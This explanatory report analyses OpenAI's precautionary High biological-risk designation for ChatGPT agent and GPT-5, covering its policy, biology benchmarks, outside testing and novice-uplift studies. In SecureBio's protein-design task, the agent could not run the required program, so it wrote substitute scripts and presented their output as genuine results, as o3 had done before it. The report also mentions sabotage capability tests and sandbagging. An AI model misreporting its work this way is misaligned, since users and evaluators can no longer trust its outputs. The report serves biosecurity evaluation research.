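# OpenAI's precautionary High biological designation for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

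## The two releases and the rule that applied to them

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. It treated both as though they could help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI called this step precautionary and did not claim to have shown that either product could give such help. The step activated safeguards that OpenAI otherwise reserves for models above a fixed level of capability, which it calls High. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk.

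Most of the public evidence about the decision comes from the two products' system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its safety tests, known faults and safeguards. The developer writes the card and chooses what to include, although outside testers contributed results to both of these cards. The developer can also revise the card later, as OpenAI did on 24 April 2026, when it added a chapter on GPT-5's written reasoning more than eight months after the release.

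### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as a merger of two earlier products: deep research, which searches many sources and writes a report on them, and Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser on a remote machine. OpenAI also added a terminal for running code, and connectors for reading a user's files in services such as Google Drive. A user can therefore hand over a whole job, such as gathering figures from the web and a shared folder and turning them into slides.

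At launch, OpenAI restricted some of these capabilities. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet, and OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. The tools still matter for biology, because a model that can search for obscure publications and combine their findings is not limited to what it learned in training.

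OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system of several models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, takes the harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI calls gpt-5-main the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking the successor to o3.

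OpenAI applies the High designation to gpt-5-thinking and to gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which the same model runs extra computation in parallel on one question. ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking both descend from o3, so o3 is the natural baseline for each, and OpenAI compares them with it through most of the two system cards.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made both designations under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The framework is the company's policy for measuring capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards they call for. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version.

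OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the harm a chatbot might do falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with it through other policies.

The company tracks three areas of capability against this standard: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that the same outcome was not achievable with the tools of about 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the summary OpenAI published alongside the policy, defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe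 harm and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways.

In biology and chemistry, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors and that assistance "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI narrows this by judging the assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" and defining a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

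The comparison is between a novice with the model and the same novice with everything available in 2021, including search engines and textbooks. Because this baseline is fixed, a model's help counts even if a rival product already offers as much. The novice already knows some science. The word "known" limits the threshold to threats that others have made before; inventing a new one falls under the next level up. OpenAI associates High with the danger that terrorist groups and other non-state actors would attempt biological or chemical attacks more often and with a better chance of success.

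A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. The first is that it "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", and the policy's example is one "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". Class A, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention category, covers agents that spread easily and kill a large share of their victims. The second is that the model, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, can "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a new or already regulated biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would suffice at this level, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

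OpenAI does not state what share of novices a model must help to meet the High threshold. A model that enabled one novice in several thousand would fit the wording, and so would a far more dangerous model that enabled nearly all of them. OpenAI also gives no number for "meaningful." People could therefore still disagree about whether a model had met the threshold after a study found that novices do better with it than without it.

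There is a case for leaving a number out of the threshold. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so any percentage would come from harmless stand-in tasks and would look more exact than it was. OpenAI conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. But an open-ended threshold leaves OpenAI to judge whether a model has reached it, and outsiders have little with which to check that judgement.

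### What High requires, and who decides

Once a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. It must also protect the model from theft and tampering, with measures such as strict limits on employee access and round-the-clock monitoring. The misuse safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists several ways to argue that they do, including that users cannot extract the dangerous help or that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, but it sets no numerical standard. The biology entry is about human misuse. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misaligned conduct by the model itself when the company uses it internally on a large scale.

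OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or a laboratory study. OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so test scores alone do not determine the outcome.

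The listed outcomes do not include a precautionary designation, in which OpenAI treats a model as High without definitive evidence that it has crossed the threshold. They do not rule one out either, because OpenAI offers the list as examples of what SAG may do. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards whenever a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. In July and August 2025, it went further and released the models with the High safeguards switched on.

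A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could lead to severe harm, the protection against each route, how well that protection performed in tests, and what risk remains. SAG also weighs this report and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision, a role the policy calls OpenAI Leadership. Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without SAG's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

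*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the chief executive may deploy dangerous capabilities unilaterally and is asked, but not required, to answer to the board committee. The first claim is a fair reading, since OpenAI wrote the chief executive's final say into the policy. The second is mostly right, because although the board has the formal power to reverse a decision, nothing in the policy obliges the committee to examine a release before it happens. These points don't show whether OpenAI followed its own rules in these two cases, but they do mean that the company made the High designation itself, without needing any outside body's consent.

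For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. For models beyond High, it also commits to publishing the safeguards. It discloses this information in system cards, but reserves the right to redact or summarise any of it to protect safety or intellectual property.

### Capability and behaviour

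The cards contain evidence of what the models can do when pushed to their limits and of how they behave in ordinary use. The first doesn't establish the second, just as a car's top speed on an empty track doesn't show whether its owner speeds. To find that out, someone would have to look at a few months of ordinary journeys.

Capability evidence shows what a model can do when a tester tries to draw out its best performance. Behavioural evidence, also called propensity evidence, shows what a model tends to do, such as how often it states falsehoods or misreports its own actions. The High threshold in biology concerns capability, while the reductions in hallucination and deception that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 concern behaviour.

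OpenAI had made this distinction itself a few months earlier. For the April 2025 system card on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the evaluation company Apollo Research explicitly instructed o3 to sabotage another AI model, and o3 showed that it could. OpenAI pointed out that such a test measures how good the model is at sabotage once it has the goal, not whether it would adopt the goal on its own.

A released model's capability in biology is hard to measure because the model refuses dangerous questions. A refusal shows that the safety training worked on that occasion, but it shows almost nothing about the model's underlying knowledge, which an attacker could reach by getting around the training or by stealing the model and retraining it. OpenAI therefore trains a helpful-only version of the model to answer even unsafe requests and keeps it for internal testing.

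A model's release version can score far lower than its helpful-only version. The o3 card describes a set of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. The versions of o3 and o4-mini intended for release consistently refused all the questions on operational planning, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category. Anyone who tested only the release versions would have put the models' planning ability close to zero.

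OpenAI used helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking in the same way. Its policy also calls for the strongest available settings and supporting software, so that the test approximates what a capable attacker could get the model to do. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A score can also understate a model's ability if the model deliberately holds back during the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

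### The missing evidence and the months before

OpenAI writes in both cards that it does "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, and that it has chosen a precautionary approach. Its reasons for that choice differ somewhat between the cards.

The sentence is looser than the threshold it refers to. It omits the 2021 baseline and replaces "known biological or chemical threats" with "severe biological harm", although OpenAI describes this looser version as its "defined threshold". The sentence also does not mean that OpenAI found the models to fall short of High, because lacking "definitive" evidence is compatible with having a good deal of weaker evidence, which OpenAI had been collecting for some time.

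When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, SAG found that the model did not reach High in any category. But OpenAI wrote, as it had with deep research, that several of its biology tests placed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. In its June post on biology, published 29 days before ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI said that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It also said that o3 was still below that threshold and that early versions of the planned safeguards were already running on o3 and other models.

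## How biological capability was tested

OpenAI based its judgement that its models were close to High capability largely on written tests. In the summer of 2025 it gave ChatGPT agent four sets of biology questions and gpt-5-thinking the same four plus a fifth, and compared the scores with those of o3 and human specialists. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested both models separately. OpenAI also asked individual experts to try ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous tasks and rate how well it did.

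*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes most of OpenAI's tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps that hold an attacker back. The paper is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025 for anyone to download, and it includes some details of the tests that the system cards leave out. Four of the five question sets deal with working out why an experiment failed, a point where people often get stuck in laboratory work.

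### Questions about planning

The long-form biorisk questions address the threat most directly, covering what OpenAI calls the five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The model writes a long answer to each question, and a version of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, marks it against a detailed rubric. OpenAI compared these marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and revised the rubric in response to the expert's comments.

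Wallace and colleagues put the human expert baseline at roughly 20%. With web browsing, ChatGPT agent and o3 scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking also seemed able to pull together the relevant information at all five stages. The baseline is a weak comparison, though, because a rubric that lists many points favours long, thorough answers, which a model produces easily and a busy expert may not. Part of the models' lead could therefore come from the format.

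By August the test had also stopped distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that three downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, could do the same once testers got past their refusals, even without browsing. OpenAI had dropped the long-form questions from its published tests by December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, but was still using the other four question sets for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

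### Virology, and why the baseline moved

The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image to interpret. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, supplied it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists seldom write down, and that the question writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet.

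In July, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% and said every model it tested scored higher, including GPT-4o, released in 2024. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. In August, the human baseline was 22.1%, and every model again exceeded it.

SecureBio made the test harder between the July and August cards, and OpenAI did not lower its standard. In the old version, the test-taker picked one answer from a list. In the new version, several answers may be right and the test-taker has to find them all. With five options, a blind guess had a one in five chance of being right on the old version and has about a one in thirty chance on the new one. Partial knowledge also helps less, because someone who has ruled out the obviously wrong options must still decide on each of the others. Experts and models both score lower on the new version, so a July score can't be compared with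 an August one.

The two baselines also differ in smaller ways. OpenAI calls the 40% an average and the 22.1% a median, whereas Epoch AI, quoting the test's developers, gives 22.1% as the average for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists 350 questions, but its gpt-oss card refers to a final version with 322. These differences don't change the overall result. When SecureBio ran the harder version itself, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, nearly twice the expert figure.

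*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique published on the AI Lab Watch blog a week after the agent's release, adds that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Its author complains that OpenAI never explained why a model with that record fell short of giving novices meaningful help. One possible explanation is that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise the right fix among several, whereas someone in the lab has to come up with the fix unprompted.

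### Fixing a protocol without a list of answers

For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions written by FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, into short-answer questions. Each one contains a common published protocol with a glaring error added, along with the result a scientist would see after following it. The model has to give a fix for the procedure, and GPT-4o grades the answer. For comparison, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

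The scientists' median score was 42%. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models, but it still fell below that median, as did o3 and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also gives a higher baseline of 54%, which it calls the expert consensus in its system cards. Wallace and colleagues call the same 54% the 80th percentile, the score that about four in five individual experts failed to beat. These are different measures, and it is unclear from OpenAI's documents which one a model would have to match.

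o3 had once looked better on this test. In April OpenAI reported 43% for its helpful-only version with browsing, a point above the median expert. By July the figure had dropped below 42%, because OpenAI had done more to remove contamination, the problem of a model finding an answer online when the test is meant to make it work the answer out. OpenAI now filters out websites that hold the answers, runs a classifier over the transcripts to flag cheating, and reviews every flagged case by hand. The same model thus went from just above the median expert to below it with no change in what it could do.

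A low score on this test may not show that a model is unable to help a novice. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique from the time of o1-preview, questions whether the test is clearly easier than helping a novice. If it isn't, a model could score poorly and still be useful to one, particularly since a real user has time to double-check answers. The critic did not accept o1-preview's result as evidence that the model was safe in this respect. The same reasoning applies to the 2025 results, which show that the models were worse than the median specialist at finding errors in one attempt. A novice without access to a specialist might still do better with such a model than alone.

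Some of OpenAI's outside reviewers also had doubts about ProtocolQA. During the gpt-oss study, OpenAI received a recommendation to remove the test from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal no other test provided and that removing it would leave a major gap.

### Knowledge that is hard to look up

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote another multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, again spanning the five stages of creating a threat. They meant the tacit-knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field. Finding an answer might require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only someone who has tried the protocol would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Neither organisation has published the questions, so a model can't have found them online.

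All the models OpenAI tested beat the first human baseline, the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. None reached the second, the consensus baseline of 80%, which Wallace and colleagues define as the score of the most common expert answer to each question. Pooling answers this way cancels out many individual mistakes, so the consensus is much harder to match than a single good expert. Browsing helped somewhat in the July tests. In August, o3 still had the highest score of the models OpenAI compared, ahead of gpt-5-thinking.

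Refusals can make results on this test hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessors in December 2025, and OpenAI attributed the drop to more frequent refusals. If OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score would be 83.33%, above the expert consensus. The reported score probably understates what the model knew, and 83.33% probably overstates it, so neither shows whether GPT-5.2 had passed the consensus. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI also no longer listed custom post-training, the method it uses to make helpful-only models, among its ways of drawing out capability.

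TroubleshootingBench is the newest of the five tests. The outside reviewers of the gpt-oss study, who included SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, had prompted OpenAI to add a protocol test free of training-data contamination. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to substantially change at least several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions per protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result.

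OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52 after other experts reviewed them. Another 12 experts answered one question on each protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI treats the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. It introduced the test in August, too late to use it for ChatGPT agent's launch.

On this test, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3. In the gpt-oss card, published days earlier, o3 had scored below the 36.4% threshold. OpenAI does not say whether gpt-5-thinking passed it, but this may not matter much. Each question is worth nearly two percentage points, so the gap between the models is smaller than one answer. With only twelve experts, the threshold also depends on the scores of one or two people near the top of the group.

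### SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own question sets. SecureBio looked for differences by focusing on tasks that might benefit from web research. Eight members of its AI group used the helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface and entered the questions by hand.

SecureBio chose hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 always got right. On the virology test, the agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones, much as o3 would have. SecureBio also took ten questions from each of two unpublished tests of its own, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with dangerous pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers general work with molecules and cells. The agent did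 worse than o3 on these questions. However, the product seemed to have changed during testing, and the agent had begun answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual searches and code, so these results are weak evidence of what it could do when working properly.

The clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have, which SecureBio built with highly experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search, including some whose answers appear in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

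Ten questions is a small sample. A model with a 15% chance on each would get four or more right about one time in twenty. The choice of questions also favoured the agent, because SecureBio selected ones that o3 usually got wrong. Any model of similar ability that made different mistakes would look better than o3 on such a set. But the hard virology questions were chosen in a similar way, and the agent did not improve on o3 there. This difference fits SecureBio's explanation that the agent improved on o3 where it could combine many sources and was about equal to it elsewhere.

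SecureBio also tested the agent on multi-step tasks. It got a perfect score in nearly every run of a programming exercise on designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to bypass an established control and obtain a pathogen, and it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models.

In a third task, SecureBio asked the agent to generate protein sequences using a specialised biodesign program. The agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

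The agent did not complete the task, so it failed as a test of capability. The failure was also evidence about the agent's behaviour, which the testers noticed because they could see how it had produced its answer. A tester who saw only the final output might have recorded a success, and a novice would have had little chance of noticing the substitution. Capability scores for long tasks therefore depend partly on someone checking that the model did what it claimed to have done.

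Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of experience with highly dangerous viruses, also questioned the agent freely for about ten hours. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also answer a multi-part request for background, experimental design and practical advice in one exchange. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to gather and analyse sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

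### What the invited experts thought

OpenAI also had Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, test whether a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards could help design a new biological weapon, the concern behind the Critical threshold. The company's experts rated none of the sessions as Critical. The model could summarise published work on modifying biological threats, but they saw no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing one that was new, feasible and dangerous.

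In what it called expert deep dives, OpenAI had seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent. They tried it on tasks from their own fields and filled in a survey. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. This score reflects their impressions, not the share of tasks the agent completed.

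The experts thought the model performed close to the level of a specialist when it answered questions, retrieved protocols or suggested fixes. It could do days' worth of reading in minutes. It did less well when it had to operate software or complete a series of actions, which OpenAI suggested was partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

The experts expected graduate students and researchers moving between fields to benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience and can judge what they read. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill. The agent also got details wrong, and the experts estimated that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Even so, they thought the real danger was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

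These opinions match the wording of the High threshold more closely than any quiz score does, because the experts were asked directly about different kinds of user. They are also less solid evidence, because the seven experts spent a combined 21 to 35 hours on the exercise, and all of them could recognise a bad answer, so they had to guess how someone without that ability would fare. OpenAI's list of biological capability tests for gpt-5-thinking includes no equivalent exercise.

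### SecureBio's tests of gpt-5-thinking

SecureBio could test gpt-5-thinking more systematically because it had access through OpenAI's API. It ran each test ten times. The table gives the average percentage score and the standard deviation across runs.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking (13 July) | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only (26 July) | o3 | o3, helpful-only (3 April) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
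| Virology | 41.4 ± 1.7 | 37.7 ± 1.9 | 42.0 ± 0.9 | – | 22.6 |
| Virology, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8 | 40.6 ± 2.5 | 44.8 ± 3.3 | 40.4 ± 2.9 | – |
| Human Pathogen | 53.7 ± 3.2 | 42.9 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 2.1 | 46.0 ± 2.2 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 48.2 ± 1.9 | 49.2 ± 2.1 | 41.1 ± 1.3 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 46.6 ± 2.6 | 44.1 ± 3.3 | 47.3 ± 3.1 | – |

Most of the differences between gpt-5-thinking and o3 are small. Both models did far better than the human experts, who each answered questions chosen to suit their expertise. The two models also scored similarly on SecureBio's longer tasks. The helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored 0.825 and 0.830 out of 1 on a virology design task, 0.975 and 1.000 on the DNA fragment exercise, and 0.579 and 0.493 on a harder version of that exercise that also required getting around a safety check. On a task to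 program a laboratory robot, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. The safety-trained version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these longer tasks.

In the table, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on the Human Pathogen test, while the safety-trained version scored 53.7%. This is unexpected, because a helpful-only model has the same knowledge as the safety-trained one and doesn't refuse, so it should score at least as well.

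Neither refusals nor chance explains the gap well. SecureBio found refusals rare or absent on these question sets, and the difference of almost 11 points is several times the variation between runs. The two versions were different checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model taken during its development. The checkpoints SecureBio received were dated 13 days apart, and changes to the model between those dates could have affected the score.

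The training that removes refusals may also have reduced the model's ability. For gpt-oss, OpenAI made the helpful-only version with an extra round of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues found that this method can preserve ability with mild tuning of the training settings, which suggests that poorly chosen settings might reduce it. The o3 scores are consistent with this explanation, since its helpful-only version trailed by 12 points on the Human Pathogen test and by 8 on Molecular Biology. Because the drop appeared in two generations, it is harder to attribute to an unlucky pair of checkpoints. Neither helpful-only version lost much on World-Class Biology, where the model writes its own answer, so the extra training might mainly hurt performance on questions with several right options. OpenAI did not publish a test that would separate these explanations.

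On the Human Pathogen test, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking model scored about 11 points higher than the helpful-only version. A tester who relied on the helpful-only score would therefore have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-5-thinking by that amount. A cautious tester would run both versions and use the higher score.

### How much the scores can support

The error bars on OpenAI's charts cover only part of the uncertainty. OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question, which estimates how much the score would vary if the model retook the same test, but not how much it would change with different questions. OpenAI acknowledges that this can make the intervals too narrow when a test is small. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, a score of 40% on 108 questions has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, and a score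 of 36% on 52 questions has a margin of about 13. Comparisons between two models on the same questions are more reliable than these margins suggest, but conclusions about troubleshooting in general are not.

OpenAI treats all these results as lower bounds, and it took some steps to bring the scores closer to what the models could do. It ran gpt-5-thinking at a higher verbosity than customers could select, and it tested gpt-5-thinking-pro because extra parallel computation can raise scores. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer and vote, but found no improvement on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The most obvious shortfalls in the July tests had simpler causes, such as the agent's glitches and its sudden tendency to answer after one short step. OpenAI could fix such faults without making the underlying model more capable.

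Refusals became a larger obstacle to testing later models. SecureBio reported that, in a more recent round of tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular biology sets. SecureBio had to correct the scores for refusals before comparing these models with others.

Outsiders can check only some of this testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for reporting such tests well. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA and 8 of the 22 that applied to the long-form questions. On any one test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23, so OpenAI gave no less detail than its competitors.

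Even with more detail, the results would be hard to interpret. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* calls OpenAI's efforts to draw out capability "dubious" and finds it very unclear what scores would have worried the company. The first criticism is too sweeping for the biology tests, which used helpful-only models and outside testers, though the helpful-only gap and the agent's glitches partly support it. The second is harder to answer because, although OpenAI names an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, it doesn't explain how to combine results above the expert baseline in virology and below it on ProtocolQA into one judgement. All of those baselines also come from specialists, while the High threshold concerns novices.

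## What novices gained in controlled tests

The High threshold concerns novices, and the direct way to measure how much a model helps them is to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare the results. OpenAI reported one such test for the two releases, a pair of written quizzes that it ran before launching ChatGPT agent. Two outside teams published experiments on novices in February 2026, one with written and computer-based tasks and the other in a laboratory. Both used models from about the same period as OpenAI's releases, but their results came too late to inform the designations.

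### The quiz study

OpenAI ran its study in two waves. First, experienced red teamers (people who try to get models to misbehave) with no background in biosafety checked the method. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology to try to obtain harmful biological information.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about anthrax and one about abrin, a plant toxin. They had ChatGPT agent for one quiz, and search engines and other resources but no language model for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. The table shows the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

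| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 |

The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the anthrax quiz unaided and the abrin quiz with the agent, while 38 did the reverse, and five of those 38 have no anthrax score. If so, each row compares different people, and OpenAI does not say whether it assigned them at random. If the 48 were better at such questions, the abrin result would overstate how much the agent helped, and the anthrax result would understate it. Averaging the two differences cancels that imbalance and leaves a gain of about 2.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. OpenAI also describes the quiz with the agent as the second one, so practice or tiredness may have affected the scores.

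### How large a gain the quizzes could rule out

OpenAI measured the agent's effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. At a *d* of 0.6, the average person with the agent would outscore about 73% of people without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of that size and called it large, though by the usual rule of thumb 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

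OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect "in this experimental setting". The 0.95 means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6, about 95% of repeated studies would show a gain at least as big as the one OpenAI saw, so the study gave no evidence of an effect above 0.6. This alone does not prove that the effect was small, because a study with very few participants would usually get a nonsignificant result on this test whatever the true effect was.

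If the true effect were 0.6, about 5% of studies would show a gain as small as the one on the abrin quiz, and about 1% would show a result as low as the one on the anthrax quiz. The evidence against an effect that large is therefore borderline for abrin and fairly strong for anthrax. Neither was a test of whether the agent helped at all.

The published table is enough to estimate the effect on the abrin quiz. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, so each group's standard deviation is roughly

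SD = half-width of the interval × √(number of people) / 1.96.

This gives 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 when pooled. Treating the groups as independent,

*d* = 5.8 / 22.7 ≈ 0.255.

The standard error of *d* is about 0.218, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is

0.255 + 1.645 × 0.218 ≈ 0.61.

A two-sided interval has an upper bound of 0.68. Testing this estimate against 0.6 gives a p-value of 0.94, close to OpenAI's 0.95, so the reconstruction is probably near the company's calculation.

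On this quiz, a *d* of 0.6 corresponds to nearly 14 points. An agent that raised the average novice's score from 45% to 58% would therefore have an effect close to the limit of what the abrin data can rule out. The data are also compatible with no benefit. For anthrax, the same method gives a *d* of about −0.03, with a one-sided upper limit of 0.34.

On the abrin quiz, scores were also about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. A few people may have gained a lot while others gained nothing or did worse, which an average would hide. This possibility matters because a model could meet the High threshold by helping only a few novices. However, the anthrax scores were not more spread out with the agent, so chance or a difference between the groups could also explain the abrin result. Individual scores would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI did not publish them.

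### A test of the safeguards

The participants used a pre-launch version of the ordinary product, which OpenAI had trained to refuse requests for help with weapons. A small gain could therefore mean that the model refused to help rather than that it lacked the knowledge.

OpenAI lists the study among its tests of safeguards and says it offers "some additional reassurance" that novices can't readily get dangerous help from the agent. That is a fair use of the result, but the result isn't evidence that the underlying model fell short of High. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed another group using the helpful-only version. Giving contractors an unrestricted model and asking them to research anthrax would be risky, but harmless substitute tasks would have avoided much of the danger.

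OpenAI also used the quizzes to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. One remaining risk was that users might collect dangerous information piece by piece, by asking increasingly detailed questions or combining answers from separate sessions. OpenAI judged this risk low because novices in the study "were unable to gain significant uplift". Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated the argument almost word for word in the GPT-5 system card, without reporting a new study of novices. No participant in the original study had used gpt-5-thinking, which was protected by the same monitoring models but had different safety training.

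OpenAI also broadened the conclusion by using it this way. The statistical test found no evidence of a large effect in two one-hour quizzes, which does not show that novices are unable to gain significant uplift. The quizzes are also a poor test of slow, piecemeal collection of information, because each participant had the agent for a single hour of testing, while OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning.

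### Longer tasks at a computer

Novices gained much more in the experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

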